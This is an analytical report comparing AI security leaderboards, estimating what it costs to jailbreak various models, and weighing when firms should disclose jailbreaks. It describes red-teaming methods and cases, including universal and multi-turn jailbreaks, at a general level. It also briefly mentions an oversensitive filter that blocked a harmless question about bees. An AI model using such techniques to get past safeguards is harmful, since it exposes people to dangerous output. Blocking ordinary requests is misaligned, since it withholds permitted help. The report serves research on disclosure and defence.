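Cisco launched its leaderboard on March 23, 2026. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* that Anthropic had eight of the top ten places. According to Cisco's launch post, by Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, a model's score is the average of its resistance to single-turn attacks and its resistance to multi-turn attacks. Cisco calls a score of at least 85% excellent, 70% to 84% good, 50% to 69% fair, and anything lower poor.

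An average can hide a lot. Here is what the formula gives for five models when applied to the attack success rates that Conley and Chang reported in May:

| Model | Single-turn resistance | Multi-turn resistance | Average | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.8% | 88.8% | 93.3% | Excellent |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 75.3% | 86.3% | Excellent |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 66.0% | 92.1% | 79.0% | Good |
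| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9% | 26.7% | 54.3% | Fair |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 36.4% | 71.1% | 53.8% | Fair |

GPT-5.4 would count as excellent even though about a quarter of multi-turn attacks succeeded against it. Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite get almost the same average, but one is stronger against single-turn attacks and the other against multi-turn attacks, so a company building a chatbot for long conversations should not treat them as equals. The ranking also depends on giving the two kinds of attack equal weight. If single-turn attacks counted for less than about 35% of the score, Nova 2 Lite would overtake GPT-5.4. Cisco publishes the two parts separately, along with results by type of attack and content, and these are more useful than the overall rank.

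Cisco tests models without added guardrails, which it calls a fair baseline. But Sambamoorthy and colleagues note that some cloud providers apply filters that Cisco can't turn off. A model behind such a filter has an advantage on the leaderboard that it may lose on another platform.

### What the commercial hosts gain

The commercial leaderboards all direct readers towards their hosts' products. CalypsoAI introduced its board by claiming to have proved that the world's major AI models are vulnerable. F5 announced its version with a quote from an analyst, who said customers would get both a way to choose a model and the tools to control it. Cisco uses its multi-turn results in its AI Defense product as well as its leaderboard, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Lakera's *Independent, Real-World LLM Security Benchmark* advertises that the experts behind Lakera's commercial products developed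 the ranking.

This gives the hosts little reason to favour one lab over another in the ranking, though they gain if buyers conclude that even the best model needs outside protection. That conclusion is often right, but a test of models without guardrails can't measure how much a particular guardrail would help.

### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

The nonprofit FAR.AI ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. They combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red teamer put together.

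The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, FAR.AI first tried every attack on 8 requests per domain and dropped any that worked on fewer than half. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 more, again requiring half, and then tried those that passed on the full set. An attack had to work on at least 75% of the full set to count as universal.

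| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on random attacks against Grok 4.5, and the $58 is that total divided by 63. An expert would need to spend much less, because 77% of the red teamer's attacks on Grok worked, compared with 6% of the random ones.

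The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, and that $24 was enough for one in cyber alone. The technical report doesn't support the first claim. The report counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one domain, and the random search found none in biology for any of the four models. Most of the jailbreaks that the search did find worked in only one domain.

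#### A more careful estimate

Dividing spending by successes treats ten versions of one trick as ten discoveries. The technical report therefore also models an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and needs only one that works. This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on 103 to make sure they are reliable, and stops at the first success. The expected cost is

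cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × r

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, N is the number of candidates, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. The last term, r, is 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different and rises if many are near-copies, because near-copies are harder to hit upon by chance. For example, suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, one in 20 passes both tests, and r is 1.5. The attacker would spend about $53.

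The results for the two weaker models were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Gemini can no longer be broken for under $300 in any domain. Cyber, which the launch post treats as Grok's weakest domain, becomes the most expensive of the four in which Grok broke, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies or only just reached 75%. An attacker who skipped the screen would pay roughly 5 to 11 times as much. The dollar figures depend heavily on how the attacker works, but Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting FAR.AI tried.

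#### Where the $14,200 comes from

Nobody can calculate an average cost from zero successes, so FAR.AI used a standard statistical bound. If a share p of all candidates works, the chance that n random candidates all fail is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 candidates in 1,000 work. An attacker would then have to try more than 330 on average to find one that works, and the floor is the cost of trying that many.

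The bound is the same $14,200 in all 12 cases where the search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. This shared bound doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure, or that $15,000 would be enough to break either one. The real cost could be far higher, and a different kind of attack might be cheaper.

FAR.AI compares this floor with Grok's $58 when it claims that costs vary more than a hundredfold. With the more careful estimate, the floor is about 140 times Grok's cost in chemistry but only about 70 times its cost in cyber, which is still a very large difference.

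#### Errors in the judging

Three automated checks tested whether an answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. FAR.AI's staff reviewed 600 answers by hand and found that the checks wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

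In biology the software missed a third of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%, too low to count. Jailbreaks could still reach the threshold, since the red teamer's attacks included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. All four main models also blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before producing any text, so their defences there really are stronger, but the empty biology column doesn't prove that they hold.

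The judge's performance is harder to assess on the strongest models. The hand-checked sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none turned out to be a real jailbreak. This suggests that successes against such models are rare, but without any in the sample, we can't measure how many the judge would miss.

#### What the price leaves out

The figure covers only the fees for using the model. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it leaves out their time and the risk that the lab notices and closes the account. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate, although it argues that jailbreaks now do little damage to the best models' abilities.

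The test's most important omission is attacks that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The technical report adds that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop working. So the top two models haven't been tested against the attacks most likely to break them. This is reasonable for a minimum standard, which is how FAR.AI presents the test, but it makes the leaderboard a poor guide to which of the two is safer.

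FAR.AI has no product to sell, but it has had contact with the labs. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported one of FAR.AI's findings, and FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted version of the report before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. It promised to update the board with each major release. The July results don't cover Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Luna, both of which F5 now ranks.

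### Whether the rankings agree

Few models appear on several boards at the same time. Of FAR.AI's four main models, Cisco lists only Grok 4.5, although it lists more than 100 models in total, so Cisco's board can't confirm FAR.AI's order. F5 is more useful if the three older models that FAR.AI tested are included:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found | F5's CASI score in July | F5's CASI score in August |
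|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | – | 98.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 89.67 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 78.47 | – |
| Grok 4.3 | Many, including 10 in biology | 16.25 | 70.28 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 random, 385 expert | – | 45.20 |

Both boards rate the two Grok models weaker than the other three. This is modest evidence, since a random order of five models would put those two last one time in ten, and models from one developer often share defences. The boards can't confirm finer distinctions, because FAR.AI found nothing against three of the models and so couldn't separate them, while F5 put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by 11 points in July.

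F5 and FAR.AI also differ on whether Grok 4.5 is worse than Grok 4.3. In August, F5 scored the newer model 25 points lower. FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for it overall in the random search, but the 10 biology jailbreaks no longer worked.

F5 and Cisco overlap more in spring 2026. In March, F5 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a CASI score of 95.47, GPT-5.2 92.58 and Gemini 3 Pro 64.44. Applying Cisco's formula to the May rates gives 93.3%, 85.9% and 54.3%, which ranks the three models in the same order.

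Whether two firms' rankings agree also depends on whether they tested similar attacks. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano did better than the full GPT-5.4 in Cisco's multi-turn test and on F5's ARS board in April. On F5's CASI board that month, the full model beat the two smaller ones. A buyer who compared Cisco's results only with the CASI scores would wrongly think that the firms disagreed, because those scores cover different kinds of attack.

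The boards also show similar effects from reasoning. Turning it on raised Grok 4 Fast's CASI score by 10 points in October 2025, halved the multi-turn attack success rate of Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's test, and generally improved security in the tests by Bazinska et al. Comparisons between two settings of the same model on one test seem to hold across boards better than exact ranks do.

A buyer can use the leaderboards to rule out a model that does badly on several of them, but would need to test its own product to choose between two models near the top.

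### Private testing and selective publication

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best-known study of how labs can distort a ranking, examines Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbot quality by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred providers test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several variants to the real arena and gained an advantage even when the models were identical.

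A lab can legitimately use private testing to learn which version people prefer. If it releases that version, some of the higher score reflects a better product and the rest is luck. If ten identical versions each get a score with a random error of about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be 4.6 points too high on average. On F5's July board, an extra 4.6 points would have moved GPT-5.5 from seventh place to fifth.

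Labs have less opportunity to hide their worse results on security leaderboards, because F5, Cisco and FAR.AI choose the models and run the tests themselves, mostly on models that are already public. The 100-point figure doesn't apply to these leaderboards either, because Chatbot Arena's points come from votes between pairs of models and are on a different scale.

But a similar distortion is possible on F5's board, which runs on a testing product that F5 sells. A lab could buy the product, test several versions of a model against similar attacks, and release the one that did best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives no evidence that any lab has done this. Hosts could reduce suspicion by stating which ranked labs are customers and whether those labs had access to the attacks beforehand.

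The host can also be selective, since it decides which models to include, which settings to use and when to publish. In July, Claude Sonnet 5 led F5's ARS board with 98.26. In August it was missing from the top ten, where the lowest score was 83.09. Either its score had fallen by more than 15 points or F5 had left it out, and the table doesn't show which.

### Tuning to known attacks

If a lab has trained its model to resist a leaderboard's attacks, the score may overstate the model's resistance to other attacks. CalypsoAI saw signs of this in July 2025. A well-publicised multi-turn attack had become much less effective since its publication in 2024, while two of CalypsoAI's own attacks still worked well. The firm suggested that labs might be "teaching to the test". CalypsoAI sells continuous testing, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but FAR.AI made a similar assumption.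 It adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because it expected labs to have blocked the exact wording of the popular ones.

The obvious remedy is to keep some attacks secret and change them often. But when the attacks change, a higher score could come from a better model or an easier test, and readers of F5's CASI scores can't tell which. A host can keep some scores comparable by also running a fixed set of attacks and reporting those results separately. Cisco used a fixed set for the 15 models in its May report, so that comparison is fairer than one between scores from different months.

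### Stale entries

An old score can stay on a leaderboard long after the test or the model has changed. Phi-4 had an ARS score of 87.34 in all 12 of F5's monthly tables from July 2025 to June 2026, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 94.57 in eight tables in a row. Repeated attacks by autonomous agents would be unlikely to give the same score to two decimal places every month, so F5 evidently carried the old scores forward. New models on the ARS board were therefore compared with results that were up to a year old.

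F5's archive also mistakenly shows the same CASI table for February and April 2026. In F5's notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a score of 98.06 for February, which would have put it second, but the model isn't in the table. Anyone using the archive to compare the two months would find no change in any of the ten scores.

Hosts could prevent most of these problems by listing the test date, exact model version and attack-set version beside every score. Until they do, buyers can at least check whether a score has stayed exactly the same for months and, when it changes, whether most other models' scores moved in the same direction.

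## Choosing when to publish

A leaderboard host can update its scores on a schedule, but a firm that has just jailbroken a new model has to decide whether and when to publish. It can announce the result immediately, tell the lab first and publish later, or keep the technique private permanently.

The standard practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's owner, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. The delay is often 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, did much to popularise that limit. The delay gives the owner a chance to fix the flaw before attackers read about it. Because the finder publishes at the deadline even if there is no fix, the owner can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

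The practice still works reasonably well for ordinary software flaws in AI products. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in six AI coding assistants. Wiz published in July 2026, four or five months after its report reached Anthropic. By then Amazon, Cursor and Google had fixed their products, while Augment and Windsurf were still working on theirs. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, although it had added a warning to its product nine days before Wiz's report arrived.

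### Why jailbreaks fit the practice badly

Anthropic acknowledges that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw by correcting particular lines of code, but a jailbreak often exploits something general about how a model has learned to respond, so there may be no specific fault to correct. The lab can train a classifier to recognise the technique, but a variation may still get through. A weakness can also persist in later models. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a jailbreak already published for an earlier DeepSeek model worked every time.

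A fix to an open-weight model may never reach the people using it. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reported that Pliny announced a jailbreak within about a day of OpenAI releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Even if Pliny had waited longer, OpenAI could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

A private report can still help a lab with its next model. OpenAI, for example, says it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. But this benefit has no obvious deadline, because the lab may not release the next model for months and will want to keep the technique in its test set long after that.

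A technique may also work on several labs' models. In April 2025, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, from the AI security company HiddenLayer, reported that one technique worked on 21 models from eight companies, although it needed small changes for three of them (McCauley, Yeung et al., 2025). A firm coordinating a disclosure like this has to tell eight companies, which will respond at different speeds. If it waits for the slowest, the fastest gains little from its effort, but if it publishes sooner, some models will still be vulnerable.

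Finally, somebody else may find the same jailbreak during the wait. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that another person does. Over 13 weeks, or about 90 days, the chance is

1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 49%

If the weekly chance is 20%, the result is almost 95%. These rates are invented, but NeuralTrust and Tenable got the same kind of content from GPT-5 with similar attacks within days of each other, so a high rate is plausible for easy jailbreaks. A lower rate is more likely for a jailbreak that takes a team of experts many hours, and waiting to publish it protects people for longer.

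### The pull of launch day

Reporters like a short gap between a model's release and its first jailbreak. SecurityWeek put the gap in the headline *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*, and a month later it reported that the same researchers had jailbroken GPT-5 in 24 hours. Schneier on Security also put the gap in the title of a 2026 post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, which was a few sentences long and didn't indicate how serious the bypass was.

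A firm with a stock of existing techniques can be ready to test a model on the day it is released. NeuralTrust's technique was already public on June 23, 2025, 16 days before xAI released Grok-4. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) reports that the firm combined it with a technique Microsoft researchers had published in 2024 and tested the new model by hand from July 9 to July 11. The success rates were 30% to 67%, depending on the request. These are presumably per attempt, but Pignati doesn't say how many attempts there were. A lab can prepare in the same way, and xAI had those 16 days to test Grok-4 against NeuralTrust's technique.

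A story that is news because the model is new loses much of its value during a 90-day wait. If NeuralTrust had held its GPT-5 jailbreak for 90 days, it would have published on November 6, 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The technique might also have stopped working on OpenAI's newest model by then, as most of 0DIN's known jailbreaks apparently did between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

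Competition makes waiting harder still. Suppose two firms find the same jailbreak on launch day. Publishing alone that day is worth 10 to a firm, and if both publish, they share the attention and get 5 each. If both wait 90 days, the story is worth only 6, or 3 each. The lab rewards any firm that waits with a bounty, goodwill or future work worth 3. A firm that waits while the other publishes gets only that reward. The payoffs are then:

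| | Firm B publishes now | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A publishes now | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 10, B gets 3 |
| Firm A waits | A gets 3, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

Both firms would do better if both waited than if both published now. But A does better by publishing now whatever B does, since it gets 10 instead of 6 if B waits and 5 instead of 3 if B publishes. B is in the same position, so both publish. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a firm with no rival would get slightly more by publishing now (10) than by waiting (6 + 3 = 9).

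The lab could change the outcome by paying more, but the reward would have to exceed 7 to make waiting the better choice whatever the other firm did. A shorter delay would require a smaller reward. If the story were still worth 8 after a month, anything above 6 would be enough. The lab could also publicly credit whoever reported first, so that a firm that waited to publish didn't lose its claim to the discovery.

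An announcement still has value after the news has passed, which the example leaves out. NeuralTrust last updated its Grok-4 post in October 2026, 15 months after the jailbreak, and still uses the page to invite readers to try its products. A firm that published later could have a similar page, so launch-day coverage may matter less to sales than the rush to publish suggests.

### What firms did in practice

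Firms rarely say when they told the lab about a jailbreak. *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that NeuralTrust had contacted OpenAI and was waiting for a reply. The article appeared four days after NeuralTrust's post, and it's unclear whether the firm contacted OpenAI before publishing that post. NeuralTrust's head of growth said the firm would be "more than happy" to share the findings, which suggests that OpenAI didn't yet have the full details.

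HiddenLayer's post doesn't mention contact with any of the eight companies. But a journalist had probably seen the finding in advance, because the firm's newsroom dates Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) to April 24, the same day as the post.

The best-documented case from late 2026 comes from the nonprofit FAR.AI. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that Moonshot AI's model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests sent alone, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers added one short, reusable piece of text.

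| Publisher and model | Date of announcement | Days after release | Did the publisher tell the lab first? | How much of the technique appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 21 models | April 24, 2025 | Varies by model | Unknown | A complete working template |
| NeuralTrust, Grok-4 | July 11, 2025 | 2 | Unknown | The stages of the attack |
| Pliny, gpt-oss | August 6, 2025 | About 1 | Apparently not | Unknown |
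| NeuralTrust, GPT-5 | August 8, 2025 | 1 | Contacted OpenAI, but unclear when | The stages of the attack |
| 0DIN, Claude Fable 5 | June 16, 2026 | 7 | Unknown | None, only the number of jailbreaks |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026, in OpenAI's system card | 0 | Yes, before release | A general description of what it unlocked |
| FAR.AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 9, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | The general method |

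These are prominent cases, so they probably overstate how often firms rush. Where the entry is "unknown", the firm may still have told the lab. But a firm needs only one sentence to say when it made contact, so a reader can reasonably count the omission against it.

NeuralTrust redacted part of GPT-5's answer but described how the attack worked, and Çelebi's article then printed the attack messages. The method was more sensitive than the answer because it might work on a more dangerous request.

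### Publishers who wait or hold back

AISI avoids most of the conflict over timing by testing before release. It had privileged access to GPT-5.6 and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some kept working through long agent tasks. OpenAI disclosed the finding, but not the technique, in the system card on the day of the public launch, which was as early as any firm could have published such a finding. When AISI presents its own results, as in the talk by Davies, it discloses even less and may not name the model.

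A testing firm can't copy this without an invitation from the lab. AISI also doesn't need customers, so it loses nothing when its results appear deep inside someone else's document.

0DIN earns money from delaying publication. Its *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and offered paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that vendors use to patch their systems. Early access gives companies time to protect products built on a vulnerable model. But 0DIN has more to sell the longer a report stays hidden, so it has a reason to wait longer than the labs need. Each customer who reads a report early could also leak it.

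HiddenLayer has published at very different speeds. According to Hackread's *EchoGram Flaw Bypasses Guardrails in Major LLMs*, the firm found a way around several models' guardrails in early 2025, but its announcement covered GPT-5.1, which wasn't released until November. The firm may have spent those months on research rather than waiting for anyone to fix the flaw. Either way, it still had a story to publish, because the flaw also affected a new model.

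#### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In late July 2026 Pliny, who normally publishes jailbreaks at once, claimed to have one that worked across several labs' models, but withheld it for fear of "more model bans". Pliny had some reason to worry, since Hall had blamed Pliny's viral jailbreak for the suspension of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, however, Amazon's report led to the export controls.

If Anthropic is right, keeping a technique private is not enough to prevent a ban. Amazon never published its report but did discuss the matter with officials. GPT-5.6, by contrast, launched despite jailbreaks that Fortune, as summarised by *Policy Pulse*, considered arguably worse than Amazon's. One possible reason is that OpenAI had spent the previous two weeks in a limited preview at the government's request, and the White House had approved the wider release the day before. Officials may mind being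 surprised themselves more than they mind the public being surprised.

Five days after Pliny's claim, FAR.AI published the first results of its leaderboard, in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* covers only FAR.AI's own attacks, so the results neither confirm nor refute the claim. No lab or independent tester appears to have publicly confirmed the claim since. Pliny's announcement drew attention without giving attackers a technique, but readers have only Pliny's word that it is true. If Pliny didn't share the technique with the labs either, they didn't know what to fix.

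The finder can make such a claim easier to believe by showing the technique to a respected outsider, as Anthropic did when it had Moussouris read Amazon's report. The finder can also publish a cryptographic hash of the write-up, a short code computed from the text that reveals nothing about it. Anyone who later sees the full text can check it against the hash. A match would settle who was first by proving that the text existed when the hash was published, but it would not prove that the jailbreak worked.

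### Where a firm can report a jailbreak

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit potential cyber jailbreaks of the model. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. This makes a private report more useful, since a lab that reads reports only on weekdays could lose days while a technique is spreading.

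Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems run by labs, security bodies and incident databases. Their results for the three labs, which predate Anthropic's new programme, were:

| Channel | Intended for | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Coordination with other organisations | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
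| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes | Allowed |
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes | Allowed |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No | No |

The right channel for reporting a flaw isn't always obvious. Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of the company's four categories of prompt attack, but sends the fourth, content violations, elsewhere. It may therefore be the wrong place to report that a Google model gave a prohibited answer. OpenAI has more than one channel that could cover the same problem. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

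Where the last column reads "Allowed", a programme may still require the lab's permission to publish, or silence until there is a fix. The terms differ between programmes, and a firm should read them before it submits anything, because it may be giving up the right to choose its own date. It should also check that an agreement with one lab leaves it free to warn the others. Bounty contests can have stricter rules than ordinary reporting channels. OpenAI was running a $500,000 red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss when Pliny posted the jailbreak, and Dataconomy wrote that going public had probably hurt Pliny's chances of a prize.

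Reports can also reach more people than the firm expects. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when someone identifies a significant jailbreak. That is sensible, but it means a firm can't rely on Anthropic to keep such a report from officials.

Labs seem much less willing to tell each other about flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. Whoever finds a cross-model jailbreak therefore has to contact each lab separately and fill in a different form each time. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms collect only the model's name. Of the 12 reporting systems, only Google's and that of CERT, a long-established coordination centre for software flaws, include a question about whether the reporter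 has published the flaw or is about to. A firm reporting to any other lab should volunteer its planned publication date.

#### Attempts to build a shared system

Researchers have proposed shared systems for disclosing AI flaws. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, adapted the software practice of coordinated disclosure to AI and added an independent panel to settle disputes. Such a panel could have considered the June 2026 disagreement between Anthropic and Pliny over whether Pliny had achieved a real jailbreak. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would route reports by subject. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

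FLARE-AI is a working version of this idea. Longpre and colleagues built it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter fills in one form with as few as six required fields and can then send the report to any of dozens of labs, agencies and databases. The system doesn't store reports, so it doesn't create a central collection of unfixed jailbreaks that would attract thieves. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up fixes. It also can't make eight labs work at the same pace, so the firm still has to choose a publication date.

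### Publishing early or waiting

The best argument for publishing early is that people at risk can protect themselves. This argument is strongest for indirect prompt injection, where the victim is an ordinary user who could, for example, stop an agent from reading email until there is a fix. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker. Companies with products built on the model can still add monitoring, but for that they mostly need to know that the weakness exists and what kind it is, and rarely need the technique to be made public.

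Publicity can also push a lab to act. Firms might lose patience with private channels when a lab doesn't reply, as happened with NeuralTrust's message to OpenAI. But a lab in a hurry may choose a crude fix. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the fix for Fable 5 has slowed defenders down, and says every US lab is under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails so that the government doesn't single it out. She gives the example of a biological weapons filter that reacted to a question about flatulence in bees. When a firm reports a technique, it can reduce this risk by also telling the lab which harmless requests resemble it.

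Publishing a technique also makes it available to people who could never have found it themselves. HiddenLayer's post is the clearest example. McCauley and colleagues wrote that anyone with a keyboard could now get help with weapons of mass destruction, called the weakness difficult to patch, and printed the complete template. They could fairly argue that if the labs couldn't fix it, waiting 90 days would have made no difference. That is a good reason to tell the public about the weakness early, but it doesn't justify printing the template, because attackers can use a flaw for longer when nobody can fix it quickly.

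Waiting also gives a firm time to check its claims. 0DIN published its disputed explanation of the Fable 5 suspension four days after the suspension, when the cause was still unclear to outsiders. A few more days would let a firm count its failed attempts and try the same request without the jailbreak.

A firm has fairly good reasons to announce a jailbreak early but weak reasons to release the technique at the same time. If it withholds the technique, it can keep most of the launch-day publicity while giving attackers little help. Readers can then check less of the claim, so the firm should at least publish details that don't help attackers, such as the model version, the number of attempts and how often the model complied with plain requests.

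### An order of decisions for a firm with a finding

1. Reproduce the result in a fresh session, and record the exact version, settings and date. If it works only once in many attempts, the firm can still report it, but has less reason to hurry.
2. Work out whether the problem is an ordinary software flaw, such as an approval prompt that shows the wrong file. If it is, use normal coordinated disclosure with a 90-day limit.
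3. Find out whether the technique is already public. If it is, withholding it protects few people, and the only news is that it works on this model. The firm can tell the lab and publish a day or two later.
4. If the technique is new, have a specialist judge what it gives an attacker beyond existing tools. When the gain could be serious, the firm should report privately and plan never to publish the working technique, whatever the lab does.
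5. Check other labs' models, without seeking more dangerous output than the check requires, and tell all the affected labs on the same day. Before accepting any programme's terms, make sure they allow this.
6. Propose a date. Thirty days seems a reasonable starting point for a jailbreak, because Anthropic needed about three weeks to block the technique in Amazon's report, under exceptional pressure. The firm can extend the limit if a lab is making progress, or shorten it if attackers start using the technique.
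7. Publish the result and the general kind of attack, and say when each lab heard about it and how it replied. If the firm wants to announce something before the date, it can publish the bare result and a hash of the full report, provided the terms it has accepted permit that.

The fourth decision is the hardest to leave to the firm, because serious findings promote it best. A firm could reduce the temptation to publish for publicity by writing its disclosure policy before it has anything to disclose and by giving the final say to someone outside the sales team.

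## Working with the labs whose models are attacked

A testing firm rarely has complete control over what it publishes. The lab may pay for the test, sponsor the contest, or provide the account the firm uses for its attacks, and each arrangement gives the lab a different kind of influence over the results.

| Relation to the lab | Who decides on publication | Main drawback for the firm | Example |
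|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvited outsider | The firm | It may break the lab's terms of service and lose its account | Pliny's attack on Fable 5 |
| Bounty participant | The firm, within the programme's rules | It may have to wait or ask permission | Anthropic's HackerOne programme |
| Contest host with lab sponsors | The host, often in consultation with the sponsors | Readers may suspect that sponsors influenced the ranking | Gray Swan's $300,000 contest |
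| Paid tester under a confidentiality agreement | Usually the lab | It can't advertise its best findings | Gray Swan's private arenas |
| Subsidiary | The parent company | Its results on rival models look partial | Promptfoo, under OpenAI's purchase |

### What a paid tester can publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that assess models before release. These organisations sign nondisclosure agreements. They may use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Anything they obtained from a model version is confidential if that version is still unreleased on the planned publication date.

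These terms suit a research nonprofit better than a testing firm. A blog post that offers a free scan is hard to describe as non-commercial, so the firm would need special permission to publish it. A competitor that had never worked for OpenAI could attack the released model and announce the result on launch day. A paid tester that had broken an early version would have to keep its finding confidential even after OpenAI released the fixed version. One of the excerpts ends confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret, but by then few buyers would care about the model.

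OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, although the excerpts don't limit its right of approval to those two grounds. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published assessments of OpenAI models after such a review. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the results, but a tester that wants another contract still has a reason to be tactful.

The excerpts are illustrative, and OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red teaming, so its contracts with red teamers may differ.

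### Gray Swan's several roles

Labs hire Gray Swan for private testing and also sponsor its public contests. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), which cover its ordinary customers, require each side to keep the other's confidential information secret for five years, or longer for trade secrets. They allow the firm to publish combined statistics from customers' use of its services if the statistics don't identify the customer. Its contracts with labs may differ, but under similar terms it could publish the average failure rate of its clients' models without saying which model did worst.

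Gray Swan does not always name the models attacked in its contests. Several of the 22 models in the 2025 contest were unreleased at the time, and seven stayed anonymous in the published results. In the March 2026 paper, Gray Swan named all 13 models.

The labs helped produce that paper. Of its 31 authors, 17 work at Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, nine at Gray Swan and five at government institutes. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic proposed the contest and made suggestions about its design and the paper, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI gave feedback on the paper. These labs therefore had advance notice of the results. It isn't clear from the paper's account of who did what whether any of them could have blocked publication or had its model's name removed.

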